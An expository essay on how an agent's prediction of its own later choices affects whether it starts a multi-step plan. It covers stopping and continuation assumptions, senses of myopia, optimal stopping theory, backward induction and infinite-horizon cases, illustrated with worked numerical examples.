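# How predictions of one's own later choices decide whether a multi-step plan is carried out

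## Multi-step plans and the prediction of one's own later choices

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm or machine, should choose when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. Much of the theory deals with single choices, such as whether to take a bet. But many plans require several choices over months or years and bring no benefit until the last one is made. A student who enrols on a course and then drops out has spent the fee and has no degree. So when deciding whether to enrol, she has to estimate, among other things, what she will do in the second year. She has good reason not to enrol if she expects to drop out. She may have good reason to enrol if she expects to keep going, but whether she is right depends on choices she has not made yet.

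### Trees, plans and expected utility

Decision theorists draw such problems as trees. The tree begins at a choice node, where the agent must pick an act, and each branch from that node represents an available act. A branch may lead to an outcome, another choice node, or a chance node, where the state of the world determines what follows (the bridge holds or it does not). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* contrasts this sequential picture with the static one, a table with a row for each act and a column for each way the world might be. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, uses the term "continuation subtree" for the part of the tree that still lies ahead once the agent has reached a given node.

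To compare acts, the agent needs a number for how much it values each outcome, its utility, and a probability for each outcome given each act. Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, states the classical rule this way:

EV(A) = Σ U(O) · P(O | A), summing over the outcomes O.

For each act A, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability if the agent does A, and adds up the products. The agent then picks the act with the highest total. A ticket that costs 1 and has an even chance of paying 5 is worth 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5. Doing nothing, the null act, is worth 0 here and in all the examples below, so the agent buys the ticket.

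A plan is a sequence of acts that the agent chooses at different times, with a payoff that depends on more than one of them. The classical rule selects only the present act, not a whole plan, and treats the agent's later acts as something to predict.

Pollock thinks it is a mistake to evaluate acts one at a time. In his example, an agent has a one-ton truck, a ton of gold and a ton of silver. It can carry both metals in one trip and risk damaging the truck's springs, or it can make two trips. If the agent compares only single acts, carrying both metals at once is best, because a trip with the gold alone leaves the silver behind. But if there is time for two trips, making both may well be better. Pollock concludes that the proper objects of rational choice are plans, and that a single act is often rational only because it belongs to a good plan.

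### What the formula leaves open

Pollock also mentions another reading of the haulage example, in which the first trip may have no well-defined expected value on its own. To apply the formula to "carry the gold", the agent needs the probability that the silver arrives too. The agent can't work out that probability from facts about the truck, the road or the cargo alone, because it depends on whether the agent comes back for the silver.

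Writing the later acts out separately makes the gap visible. Let *a* be the present act and *b* any sequence of later acts. Then

V(a; s) = Σ s(b | a) · Σ P(o | a, b) · U(o),

where the outer sum runs over the later sequences *b* and the inner one over the outcomes *o*. The term s(b | a) is the probability the agent gives to its own doing *b* after doing *a*. This is its self-prediction. (If the agent will learn something along the way, s has to give probabilities for its acts at each later choice node, since it may act differently depending on what it learns.) P describes how the world responds to acts, and s describes the agent. An agent can know P perfectly and still be unable to rank its present options. Until it has some s, the one-step procedure is incomplete.

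Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that standard accounts of learning agents give an agent beliefs about an environment that does not include the agent itself. In their framework, the agent predicts its own actions as well as what it will perceive, and they also call predicting its own actions "self-prediction".

Hammond argues that what an agent does at a later node of a decision tree is not settled until it arrives there and chooses, whatever it intended beforehand. This makes it doubtful that the agent can avoid predicting its later choices by choosing the plan as a unit, as Pollock recommends. The reference-work entry *Decision trees* uses expected value to identify a "best choice path", which sounds as if the agent could select every act on the path today. But adopting a plan is not the same as performing its later acts,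 though it may make them more likely and may be excellent evidence that they will follow.

Pollock's own definitions support this. An agent counts as trying to execute what he calls a simple linear plan only if, after trying the first step, it tries the second when it can, and so on to the end. In the notation above, that definition sets s to 1 for every planned act the agent is able to try. Choosing between plans therefore still involves a self-prediction, and a rather confident one.

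An agent can treat its later choice as one more uncertain fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does this with Ulysses, who must decide whether to sail past the Sirens free or tied to the mast. The columns of his decision table, which normally list states of the world, are "later choose sirens", with probability 1, and "later choose Ithaca", with probability 0.

### Two steps

A 2021 online exchange about the design of artificial agents compared two predictions an agent can make about its own later choices. The two predictions lead to opposite acts in the same problem. Under the stopping assumption, the agent predicts that it will take only null acts after its present decision. Under the continuation assumption, it predicts that it will make its later decisions with the same procedure it is using now.

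Take a plan with two steps. Starting costs 1, finishing costs 1, and a prize of 5 comes only if the agent does both.

An agent that makes the stopping assumption expects to lose 1 and win no prize if it starts. Starting is therefore worth −1 and doing nothing is worth 0, so it does nothing.

An agent that makes the continuation assumption has to work out what its procedure would choose at the second node. By then the first cost is gone whatever it does. Finishing brings 5 and costs 1, for a gain of 4, against 0 for stopping there, so it would finish. Back at the first node, then, starting leads to the prize and to both costs: 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. It starts. (Solving the tree from its last choice back to its first in this way is backward induction.)

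The two agents have the same utilities, face the same tree and apply the same rule of picking the highest value. They differ only in s. Between them lie agents that are unsure of themselves. If the agent expects to finish with probability *p* once it has started, it pays 1 for certain and gains 4 with probability *p*, so starting is worth

−1 + 4p.

Starting is worth more than zero when *p* exceeds 1/4. The agent therefore doesn't start at *p* = 0.2, where starting is worth −0.2, but does at *p* = 0.5, where it is worth 1.

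By Pollock's theorem, the value of a linear plan is the sum of what each step adds, given the steps before it. Here starting adds −1 and finishing adds 4, so the plan is worth 3. The stopping agent does not dispute these figures, but it leaves the 4 out of the value of starting because it does not expect the second step to happen.

Some failures to finish a plan do not belong in an agent's prediction of its own choices. Pollock describes someone who puts the water on for tea, opens the cupboard and finds no tea bags. A 30 per cent chance of an empty cupboard lowers the value of boiling the water by as much as a 30 per cent chance of losing interest. But the agent cannot change what is in the cupboard by deliberating. Losing interest depends on what the agent decides when the time comes, so that decision can make a forecast of whether it will lose interest wrong.

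An agent may also lack the time or ability to analyse its later choices. For that case, Hammond proposes cutting the decision tree short and attaching to each cut a "subjective evaluation", a single number that estimates what the missing subtree would be worth. In the two-step problem, the agent will start if its estimate is above 1. The proposal is practical, but it assumes the agent will make the best choice at every later node, because Hammond defines the target of the estimate as the subtree's value under a complete analysis. That value is 4, but for an agent that will finish only one time in five, the right figure is 0.8, so it should not start.

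### Ten steps

Doubt about whether one will continue matters much more in longer plans. Suppose a plan has ten steps that cost 1 each, with a prize of 20 after the last. After each step, the agent continues with probability *q* and otherwise stops for good. If it has *n* steps left and takes the next one, its expected prize is 20qⁿ⁻¹. Its expected cost is 1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹, because it takes each later step only if it gets that far.

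| Chance of going on after each step | Steps left | Expected prize | Expected cost | Takes the next step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | yes |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7.75 | 6.51 | yes |
| 0.8 | 10 | 2.68 | 4.46 | no |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4.19 | 4.16 | yes, barely |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | no |

An agent that is 90 per cent sure it will carry out each step has only a 39 per cent chance of reaching the end, but starting is still worthwhile. At 80 per cent, the chance of reaching the end falls to 13 per cent, and starting is no longer worthwhile. The break-even point is a *q* of about 0.87, where the agent completes the plan 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent in the two-step problem. The longer plan therefore hardly changes how likely completion has to be, but it raises the reliability the agent needs at each step from one in four to nearly nine in ten.

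The fourth row is odd because the agent refuses to begin at q = 0.8 but would carry on if someone else had done the first two steps, leaving eight. It would also carry on at every later node, so if its own procedure makes the decisions there, it will continue every time, not 80 per cent of the time. Its forecast is therefore too pessimistic about the last eight steps. Suppose it corrects the forecast for those steps and keeps its doubts about the first two. Reaching the point where eight steps remain is then worth 20 − 8 = 12, and starting is worth −1 + 0.8 × (−1 + 0.8 × 12) = 5.88, so it should begin. This correction is justified only if the 0.8 was a guess about its own decisions. If it reflected the risk of illness or broken equipment, the original refusal was sound.

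### Three things people mean by "myopic"

Writers on these problems often call an agent myopic, but they do not all mean the same defect. The agent may ignore later rewards, it may consider rewards at any distance but ignore its own later choices, or it may predict those choices but ignore its influence on them.

Three simple problems distinguish these agents. In the first, the agent gives up 1 now and receives 5 next year without doing anything more. The second is the two-step plan, which the later self is certain to finish. In the third, the agent has only a 0.2 chance of finishing the two-step plan, but when it starts, it can give up an extra 0.5 for a reminder that raises the chance to 0.9. The figures are the values each agent computes.

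| What the agent ignores | Pay 1 now, receive 5 later | Start, sure to finish | Start and buy the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later rewards | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Its own later choices (stopping assumption) | 4 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Its influence on its later choices | 4 | 3 | −0.7 |
| None of these | 4 | 3 | 2.1 |

Hubinger's precise term for the agent in the top row, in *Open Problems in Myopia*, is "time-limited myopic". This agent has a time discount rate of zero, meaning that later rewards count for nothing (an economist would say a discount *factor* of zero). *Planning Horizon*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, uses the word more loosely, applying "greedy or myopic" to an agent that looks only one time step ahead. Its example of a two-stage problem is a doctor who can test before treating. A doctor who looked one stage ahead would consider neither the patient's recovery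 nor the choice of treatment, so "myopic" here means ignoring both later rewards and later choices.

An agent that ignores its later choices may assume either that it will carry out the rest of its plan or that it will do nothing more. Hammond retells the Sirens story from the perspective of the sailors who died, who made the first assumption. They expected to get home early by steering near the island, and their decision tree left out the node at which they would hear the song and choose whether to stay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise uses "naïve or myopic" for an agent that treats every path through the tree as open and sets off on the best one, without asking what it will want to do later. Such an agent always starts the two-step plan, even when it will never finish, whereas the stopping agent, which assumes it will do nothing after the first step, never starts the plan,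 even when it would finish.

A one-step procedure need not be short-sighted about rewards, because the value formula counts outcomes in full however distant they are. In the ten-step problem, an agent with q = 1 accepts ten losses before it gets anything in return, even though it chooses one act at a time and never chooses the plan. Chess programs work similarly. As Hammond notes, neither people nor computers can follow most continuations to the end of the game, so the program searches some way ahead and puts a value on the positions it reaches. It then plays one move, though that value stands for everything that might follow.

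The same separation can be deliberate. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, about a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method optimises each of an AI system's actions only against a human's judgement of whether that action is generally good. The optimisation ignores later rewards, but the human can look as far ahead as she likes when deciding whether to approve. She still has to estimate whether a plan will be finished, which the one-step procedure could not do by itself. If the system's next action would start the two-step plan, she should approve it only if she thinks the chance of the plan being finished is better than one in four.

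## Assuming one will stop after the present decision

An agent that makes the stopping assumption lists the acts open to it, values each as if only null acts followed, and does the best one. The outer sum in the value formula then shrinks to a single term:

V(a; stop) = Σ P(o | a, null acts) · U(o).

At the next moment the agent repeats the procedure and may find another act worth doing, in which case its forecast that it would stop was false. The agent does not learn from the mistake, because the forecast is part of the procedure rather than a belief that evidence can change.

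### What a stopping agent still does

The stopping agent refuses to start the two-step plan, but it takes any step that is worthwhile by itself. Suppose each step of a ten-step task uses up 1 unit of value and immediately produces 2. The agent takes the first step for a net gain of 1, expecting to stop there. It then takes the second step for the same reason, and continues this way through all ten. It gains 10 in total, after wrongly predicting nine times that it would stop after the current step.

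Now suppose the same 20 arrives as a payment of 4 after every second step. The first step is worth −1, so the agent never moves. However long the task is, the agent continues as long as each step improves its position, valued as if it stopped there, and it stops before the first step that would make the position worse. Computer scientists call this kind of search hill climbing.

If the whole prize of 20 comes at the end, the agent can finish a plan that someone else began only when just the last step remains. The tenth step is then worth 20 − 1 = 19, but with only eight steps done, the ninth is worth −1 because the agent assumes it will stop before the tenth.

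The assumption covers only the agent's own later choices, so the agent expects machines and other people to carry on as usual. If a contractor offers to do all ten steps for 15, the agent hires him, because hiring is a single act worth 20 − 15 = 5. An agent that trusted itself to continue would do the work itself for 10 and end up 5 better off than by hiring. The agent that expects to stop would pay the contractor anything up to 20, because it doesn't think it could do all the work itself.

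*Limited Foresight* (Lilico, 2003), a thesis on decision-makers who cannot see to the end of a problem, describes a similar "naive" agent that acts as if the problem ended at its horizon of foresight. With a horizon of one round, this agent would also refuse the two-step plan. Unlike the stopping agent, which leaves out only its own later acts, it would refuse the contractor too if his work took longer than a round, because it leaves out everything beyond the horizon.

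Lilico also reports the economist Ariel Rubinstein's objection to using the naive agent in games: the other players know what the agent will do in later rounds, while the agent is wrong about it. The stopping agent has the same problem, since a neighbour who has watched it take six paying steps will expect a seventh, but the agent will not. Lilico accepts the objection for games but would still use the naive agent for finite one-person problems in which the agent is unaware of its limited foresight.

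### One more look, then stop

Mathematicians have studied the stopping assumption most closely in the theory of optimal stopping, which asks when to stop gathering offers or evidence and take what one has. Let Yₙ be the payoff from stopping after *n* observations. Thomas Ferguson's textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* defines the one-stage look-ahead rule, under which the agent stops at the first *n* where

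Yₙ ≥ E(Yₙ₊₁ | what it has seen so far).

The agent compares stopping now with making exactly one more observation and then stopping. Writers also call this the myopic rule. It is myopic in that the agent ignores the possibility that it will later choose to continue, though it still takes later rewards into account.

In these problems, the theory treats collecting something, such as an offer or the reward for a guess, as part of stopping. If collecting were a separate later act, an agent that expected only null acts after its present decision would see no point in looking at anything.

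A seller receives offers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Each new offer costs her 0.02 to obtain, and earlier offers stay open. If her best offer so far is *m*, the next one beats it with probability 1 − *m*, and by (1 − *m*)/2 on average when it does. One more offer therefore raises her best offer by (1 − *m*)²/2 on average.

| Best offer so far | Expected gain from one more | Cost | Asks for another? |
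|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.02 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.02 | yes |
| 0.7 | 0.045 | 0.02 | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.02 | no |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.02 | no |

The gain equals the cost at m = 0.8, so she accepts the first offer of 0.8 or more. No other rule does better, however far ahead she plans.

The reason is that her best offer never falls. Once it reaches 0.8, another offer is not worth its cost, then or at any later stage. Chow and Robbins introduced the general condition in 1961. A problem is monotone if, whenever the one-stage rule stops, it would also stop at every later stage, whatever the agent saw in the meantime.

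In a monotone problem with a fixed last stage J, the one-stage rule is optimal, which can be proved by backward induction. Suppose the rule stops at stage *n*. It would then also stop at J − 1, so stopping there is at least as good as going on to J. At J − 2, going on leads to a stage where stopping is best, and the rule's comparison shows that stopping at J − 2 is at least as good as that. Repeating this step back to *n* shows that stopping at *n* is optimal. If the rule continues at *n*, then going on for one stage and stopping there is better than stopping now, and the best strategy does at least as well.

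In a monotone problem, then, the stopping forecast is true whenever the agent stops because of it. When the agent continues, the forecast may be false, but the error only leads the agent to undervalue the option they are taking anyway. The seller initially values her search at 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48, but she will see five offers on average and accept one that averages 0.9, for a net 0.9 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.8. She still searches correctly. But if a rival offered her 0.6 at the outset to abandon the search, she would accept and end up 0.2 worse off. That option makes the problem non-monotone, because she would stop at the start but continue after a poor first offer.

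An agent in a monotone problem does not need to know how much time it has, because the same myopic rule is optimal for every time horizon (*The Monotone Case Approach for the Solution of Certain Multidimensional Optimal Stopping*, 2017). *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* derives as a corollary that looking *k* stages ahead leads to the same choices as the one-stage rule.

In problems with no last stage, the value with a deadline must also approach the value without one as the deadline moves later. The seller's problem meets this condition. In a counterexample from *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, an agent in effect owes a debt of just under 1, and each round either clears the debt or roughly doubles it, with equal chances. The debt is certain to clear eventually, so an agent that can wait should do so and pay nothing. But playing one more round and then stopping always looks slightly worse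 than paying now, so an agent that compares only those two options pays at the start.

The one-stage rule can also lead an agent never to stop. Suppose the agent can collect n/(n + 1) after *n* rounds and gets nothing if it never stops. One more round always increases the amount it can collect, so it never stops and gets nothing. This problem has no optimal rule, since stopping one round later is always better. The chapter shows that when an optimal rule does exist, continuing is right whenever the one-stage rule continues, so its only mistakes are stopping too early.

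### When the rule stops too early

In the chapter's simplest example of this assumption failing, the payoff is 1 for stopping at once, 0 after one stage, 2 after two, and 0 from then on. The agent assumes it will stop after one more stage, so it compares 1 with 0 and stops at once. It would get the payoff of 2 if it predicted instead that it would go on to some fixed later stage and stop there whatever it saw. The chapter credits this "one-time look-ahead rule" to Biesterfeld.

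The same problem can arise when an agent gathers evidence. Suppose two hidden bits are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent guesses whether they are equal and receives a payoff of 1 if it is right. Before guessing, it may test either bit or both, and each test reduces its payoff by 0.1.

| Tests | Chance of a right guess | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
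| One | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Two | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Knowing one bit doesn't help the agent guess whether the two match, because the other bit is still equally likely to match it or not. An agent that assumes it will stop after one test therefore expects 0.5 from guessing now and 0.4 from testing first, so it guesses without testing. Even if each test subtracted only 0.001, the agent would compare 0.5 with 0.499 and still not test. Testing both bits would give it 0.998.

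If the first test were free, the agent would then buy the second, which raises the value of its position from 0.5 to 0.9. So the problem is not monotone, and the agent is wrong to assume it would stop after one test. If it assigned probability *p* to buying the second test, buying the first would be worth 0.4 + 0.4*p*, which is better than guessing at once when *p* exceeds 1/4. This happens to be the same threshold as in the two-step plan.

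Looking further ahead would solve this case but not others like it. If the agent must say whether the number of ones among any number of hidden bits is odd or even, its chance of being right stays at 0.5 until it has tested every bit. A rule that looks ten tests ahead, for example, fails with eleven bits.

An alternative is to change what counts as one step. If a laboratory sells both tests as a package for 0.2, the stopping agent buys it, since 0.8 is more than 0.5. *A General Method for Finding the Optimal Threshold in Discrete Time* (2017) uses a related idea on a family of stopping problems that are almost never monotone. The method samples the process only at moments chosen so that the observed sequence moves in one direction. Under an added condition, the reduced problem is monotone and its myopic solution is also optimal for the original problem. Someone still has to find the right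 packages or moments, which takes a kind of planning the stopping agent does not do.

Learning often makes a problem non-monotone, because an observation can change how much the next one is worth. In an example from Ferguson's chapter, an agent estimates the average of a count, and each observation carries a penalty of one millionth. The agent begins fairly sure that the average is about 0.01. One more observation would reduce its expected squared error by 0.99 millionths, just less than the penalty, so it stops. But about one time in a hundred the first count will be above zero, which would leave the agent less certain than before and make a second observation worth nearly two millionths. Looking two stages ahead is not enough to make the first observation worthwhile. The agent does make it under a rule of considering one observation followed by a choice of whether to go on to the forty-first.

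*Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (Ano, 2026) finds a similar effect in problems where the agent watches a series of trials and tries to pick out the last success. If the agent has to learn the chance of success as it goes, the problem is in general no longer monotone, and the agent has to use backward induction.

Ano also studies agents that may stop several times and add up the rewards. Using one stop now leaves the others for later, so its value is today's reward plus the expected value of the best use of the remaining stops. Calculating this value requires the agent to predict good later choices, even before it looks one step ahead. A problem that is monotone with a single stop may not be monotone with several. Ano gives an example in which looking one step ahead is strictly worse than optimal, and proves that the problem does stay monotone when the expected change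 from waiting one stage does not depend on chance.

### Choosing what to compute and what to learn

Thinking takes time, so an agent may also have to decide whether to think further before it acts. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald analysed this decision in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). In their account, a computation has value only if it leads the agent to a better act. Under what they called the single-step assumption, the agent estimates that value as if it would act immediately after the computation.

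Suppose a chess program rates one move at 0.60 and another at 0.50, and each further calculation raises or lowers the second rating by 0.06 with equal probability. One calculation cannot change which move is ahead, so a program that assumes it will stop after one calculation gives it no value and plays the first move. But two upward shifts would put the second move ahead at 0.62. That happens a quarter of the time and gains 0.02, so the pair of calculations is worth 0.005. If the time they use is worth less than that, the program should have kept calculating.

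Such errors may be worth accepting because planning one's thinking also requires thinking, and the amount required grows quickly. Solving a stopping problem exactly means storing a value for every possible history. With ten possible results at each of twenty stages, there are 10²⁰ histories. Lilico studies a much smaller problem, modelling the reasoner as a machine with a limited number of internal states and imposing a penalty for each state. With two stages, two acts and two possible payoffs, the machine needs seven states to find the complete solution. A penalty per state of 1/128 of the payoff at risk is enough to make that solution not worth finding. Lilico admits having no standard for a realistic penalty, so the result shows that limited foresight can be rational but not how often it is.

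Decision analysts face the same problem when choosing tests. A test's value of information is the expected value of the best act after seeing the result, minus the value of the best act now. A myopic calculation treats each test as the last one the agent will run, so a doctor who followed it would order neither of two tests that are useful only together. In the early 1990s David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and Blackford Middleton proposed estimating the value of a whole set of tests by adding up the weight of evidence from each. This handles cases where many weak tests together could change a decision. In its simplest form it would not help with the two hidden bits, because neither test alone gives any evidence about whether the bits are equal.

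An agent can also expect to go on acting but to stop learning. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and colleagues call such agents "update-myopic" in their online textbook on modelling people's decisions. An update-myopic agent plans its acts and counts rewards over the whole problem, but it assumes that it will stop changing its beliefs after a set number of observations. If that number is one, it will not test the two bits, because it expects to learn nothing from the second result. If the number is two, it will test both. Unlike an agent that expects to stop acting, it will carry out the ten-step plan with a prize of 20 at the end, because that plan involves no learning.

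### Choosing by a local score

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different form of short-sightedness that is easy to confuse with assuming one will stop after the present decision. It concerns language-model agents, which use the kind of system behind chatbots to carry out tasks. The paper argues that when such an agent reasons step by step, it can be understood as choosing the act with the highest local score, such as how plausible the next step looks. This score need not reflect what the act leads to.

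In the separation result, an agent chooses between two acts, *a* and *b*, and the score favours *a*. Each act leads to a state with only one available act, which yields 0 after *a* and M after *b*, where M can be arbitrarily large. An agent that follows the score gets 0. Keeping several candidate paths open does not help if the agent ranks them by the same score, because it will drop the good path when there are enough high-scoring decoys. An agent that adds up the rewards along each path chooses *b* and gets M.

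A stopping agent would also choose *b*, because the second step is forced and the agent therefore counts M in full. For a stopping agent to go wrong, the construction would need a real choice after *b*, with M given only if the agent accepted a loss there. The theorem therefore shows what goes wrong when an agent ignores later rewards, but not what happens when it ignores its own later choices. The same is true of a further result about agents that look *k* steps ahead. Wang and colleagues put each reward one step beyond that limit, so such an agent misses them all, but the steps in between again involve no real choice.

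In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, agents answered questions by following links in a graph of facts from an entity named in the question to the answer. Each graph contained at least one path to a correct answer. The researchers compared four ways of choosing the next link. The first took the best-scoring link, and the second, beam search, kept the eight best-scoring partial paths. The third, the look-ahead method, simulated two steps. The fourth, FLARE, simulated many paths three steps deep, used the results to revise the value of the first step, took that step and planned again. The accuracy figures below are averages over four models and two agent frameworks on ComplexWebQuestions, the data set on which all four methods scored lowest. The other columns combine three data sets.

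| Method | Correct answers | Fell for a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 59.8% | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Look-ahead | 66.5% | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

The accuracy figures are better evidence than the trap figures. Wang and colleagues defined a trap as a link that ranks near the top by local score but leads somewhere much worse than another available link, so a method that follows the score will choose traps almost by definition. Beam search chose more traps than the best-score method but still answered more questions correctly.

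They also tested agents on 200 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. A standard step-by-step agent completed 61.3 per cent of them, and the same agent with FLARE completed 77.8 per cent. But a model trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4 per cent, a difference of less than one task, so an agent may learn much of the benefit of planning in training. The graph experiments used only models from the Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o families, which date from 2024, and the percentages may not hold for newer models.

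An agent using the look-ahead method also mispredicts its own later choices. When it simulates the second step, it assumes that it will choose that step by local score alone, but it will look ahead again when it gets there.

None of the four methods assumes that the agent will stop after its present decision. When the answer to a question is three links away, following one link and stopping would not answer it, so an agent that assumed it would stop would expect no benefit from the first link and would not follow it if doing so carried any penalty. An agent that follows a local score does move, and if the score happens to rise with each link towards the answer, it reaches the answer without predicting its later choices.

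## Assuming one will keep deciding in the same way

An agent that makes the continuation assumption has to predict what its procedure will choose later. The procedure chooses acts by their value, and an act's value depends on what the agent predicts it will choose after that act. So to predict tomorrow's choice, the agent must work out what it will then predict about the day after, and that prediction depends on a further one. "I will do whatever my procedure picks" is true, but the agent can't get a number for the formula from it.

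### Starting from the last choice

The circle disappears if the problem has a last choice. At that point there are no later acts to predict, so the agent can rank its options by their outcomes alone. Once it knows what it would choose at a last node, it can treat the node as an outcome with the value of that choice. The nodes just before it are now the last ones, and the agent repeats the calculation until it gets back to the present. In symbols, the value of a choice node *n* is

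W(n) = max over acts *a* of Σ P(n′ | n, a) · W(n′),

where the sum runs over the nodes and outcomes *n′* that may come next, and W of an outcome is its utility. The self-prediction *s* has dropped out of the formula, because the agent now calculates its later choices instead of assuming them.

This solves the problem of the two hidden bits, where the stopping agent guesses without testing. After one test, guessing yields 0.4 and running the other test yields 0.8, so the agent would run the other test. At the start, testing therefore yields 0.8 and guessing immediately yields 0.5, so the agent tests.

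An agent may value two acts at a later node equally, and then it cannot predict which it will choose. In a finite problem this does no harm as long as its preferences stay the same, because its earlier options have the same value whichever act it later chooses.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, also describe this procedure as treating the agent as a separate self at each point of choice, all with the same payoffs. The aim is to find a combination of acts in which no self would gain by changing its own act while the others keep theirs. If the agent never forgets anything, a suitably careful version of this search leads to the same results as choosing the best plan as a whole.

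### Testing one act at a time

A policy assigns an act to every choice node, including nodes the agent will not reach by following it. To test a policy at a node, the agent changes the act there, keeps the rest of the policy fixed, and checks whether the change raises the value from that node on. According to the one-step deviation principle, a policy is optimal if no such change improves it at any node, provided that the agent has stable preferences and perfect recall (it remembers everything it has done and learned) and the problem has a finite horizon.

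The proof starts from the end, like backward induction. Suppose policy S passes every test, but some other policy T is worth more. At some node, T differs from S but the two agree at every later node. Switching T's act to S's act at that node cannot lower T's value, since S passed the test there. Repeating this step turns T into S after finitely many switches, without lowering its value, so T cannot have been worth more than S.

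Game theorists apply the principle to games with several players, each of whom considers changing only their own policy. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) gives a short proof of this kind for games in which players get occasional chances to revise their actions before a deadline.

The tests must cover nodes the agent does not expect to reach. In the ten-step plan, each step costs 1 and a prize of 20 follows the last. The policy "never act" passes at the first nine nodes, where acting once and then stopping would lose 1, and fails only at the last, where acting wins the prize. If the agent corrects the policy there, it then fails at the node before, where acting now leads to 20 − 2 = 18. Ten such corrections turn "never act" into a policy of finishing, worth 10. But an agent that follows "never act" never gets to the last node, so if it tests only the nodes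 it visits, it will never find the mistake.

Stable preferences matter because the proof uses one set of utilities to compare all the acts. If the later self in the two-step plan values the prize at only 0.5, it will refuse to pay 1 to finish. This refusal passes the test under the later self's own utilities, even though the earlier self would have wanted it to finish.

### When there is no last step

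Suppose an agent gets a prize of 10 only if it takes every step in an endless series. Counting from step 0, taking step *t* lowers the agent's total by 2⁻ᵗ, so the losses are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and add up to 2. (The agent can finish in a finite time if each step takes half as long as the one before.) The whole plan is worth 10 − 2 = 8.

"Never act" nevertheless passes the test at every node. If the agent has taken every step so far, taking step *t* and then stopping lowers its payoff by 2⁻ᵗ and brings no prize. If it has already missed a step, the prize is gone and any further step only lowers its payoff. Taking any finite number of extra steps before stopping would not help either. Only infinitely many changes improve the policy, and the proof does not cover that case because it starts from the latest difference, which does not exist here. *Weak Subgame Perfect Equilibria and their Application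 to Quantitative Reachability* (2015) distinguishes between changing a strategy once, finitely many times and infinitely many times.

"Always act" passes every test too, because stopping at any point would save the agent at most 2 and lose it 10. So whether an agent expects always to act or never to act, it is right to do as it expects. No other deterministic policy is stable. If the agent would act now but stop later, the present step is wasted. If it would refuse now but complete every later step, refusing loses the prize. One of the two stable predictions is worth 8 and the other nothing, but the one-step procedure cannot choose between them because it never compares whole policies.

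The endless problem differs from a very long finite one. If the series had a last step, even the millionth, backward induction would lead the agent to take every step. The agent would lose almost nothing by taking the last step and would gain 10, so it would take it. Expecting this, it would also take the step before, and so on back to the start.

To restore the principle, theorists usually require the payoffs to be "continuous at infinity". Roughly, two courses of action that agree for long enough must have nearly equal payoffs, whatever happens afterwards. The prize of 10 violates this condition, because missing even the billionth step loses all of it. Suppose instead that each step pays an instalment of five times its cost, for a total of 10. The whole plan is still worth 8, but "never act" now fails at step 0, because taking that step and then stopping is worth 5 − 1 = 4.

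*Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting* (2012) notes that the standard proofs for infinite games rely on strong assumptions of this sort, which amount to discounting the future beyond some point. The argument needs only half of the condition, namely that once the agent has followed a good course for long enough, nothing it does afterwards can make its outcome much worse. *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* (2023) uses a weaker requirement, called lower-convergence, and reports that Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Klaus Ritzberger derived a version of the one-step principle from a very similar requirement in 2017.

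Without such a condition, a disastrous policy can pass every one-step test. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) discusses a case in which Satan offers Eve an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. She enjoys every piece she eats, but if she eats infinitely many, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden. A policy of eating every piece passes each test, because skipping one piece would lose her that piece without saving her place. A plan to stop after a thousand pieces fails, because eating one more would be better as long as she still stopped after that.

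Eve would do well if she could bind herself in advance to taking a large finite number of pieces. Arntzenius and his co-authors argue that standard decision theory is therefore not at fault, since it leads her to disaster only when she cannot bind herself. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, objects that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and recommends rejecting it. Even if the defence succeeds, it doesn't help an agent that has to choose one act at a time and cannot bind itself.

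### A button with no deadline

In the endless plan, the agent can choose between two correct self-predictions, but a small change to the problem leaves it with none. In the changed problem, the agent can press a button once, on any day, with no deadline. Pressing on day *t* is worth 10 − 2⁻ᵗ, so the values from day 0 are 9, 9.5, 9.75 and so on. Never pressing is worth 0.

A deterministic self-prediction specifies, for each day, whether the agent will press on that day if it has not pressed before. An agent that acts on this prediction presses on a given day exactly when it expects not to press on any later day, because waiting is worth more than pressing now if it expects to press later, and worth 0 otherwise.

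No deterministic prediction of the agent's own choices can be correct if the agent acts on it. Suppose the prediction includes pressing on day 5. The agent will press that day only if it expects not to press on any later day. But on day 6, an agent that expects never to press later will press, so the prediction is wrong about day 6. The same argument rules out predicting a press on any other day. The only prediction left is that the agent never presses, and an agent that believes this will press on day 0.

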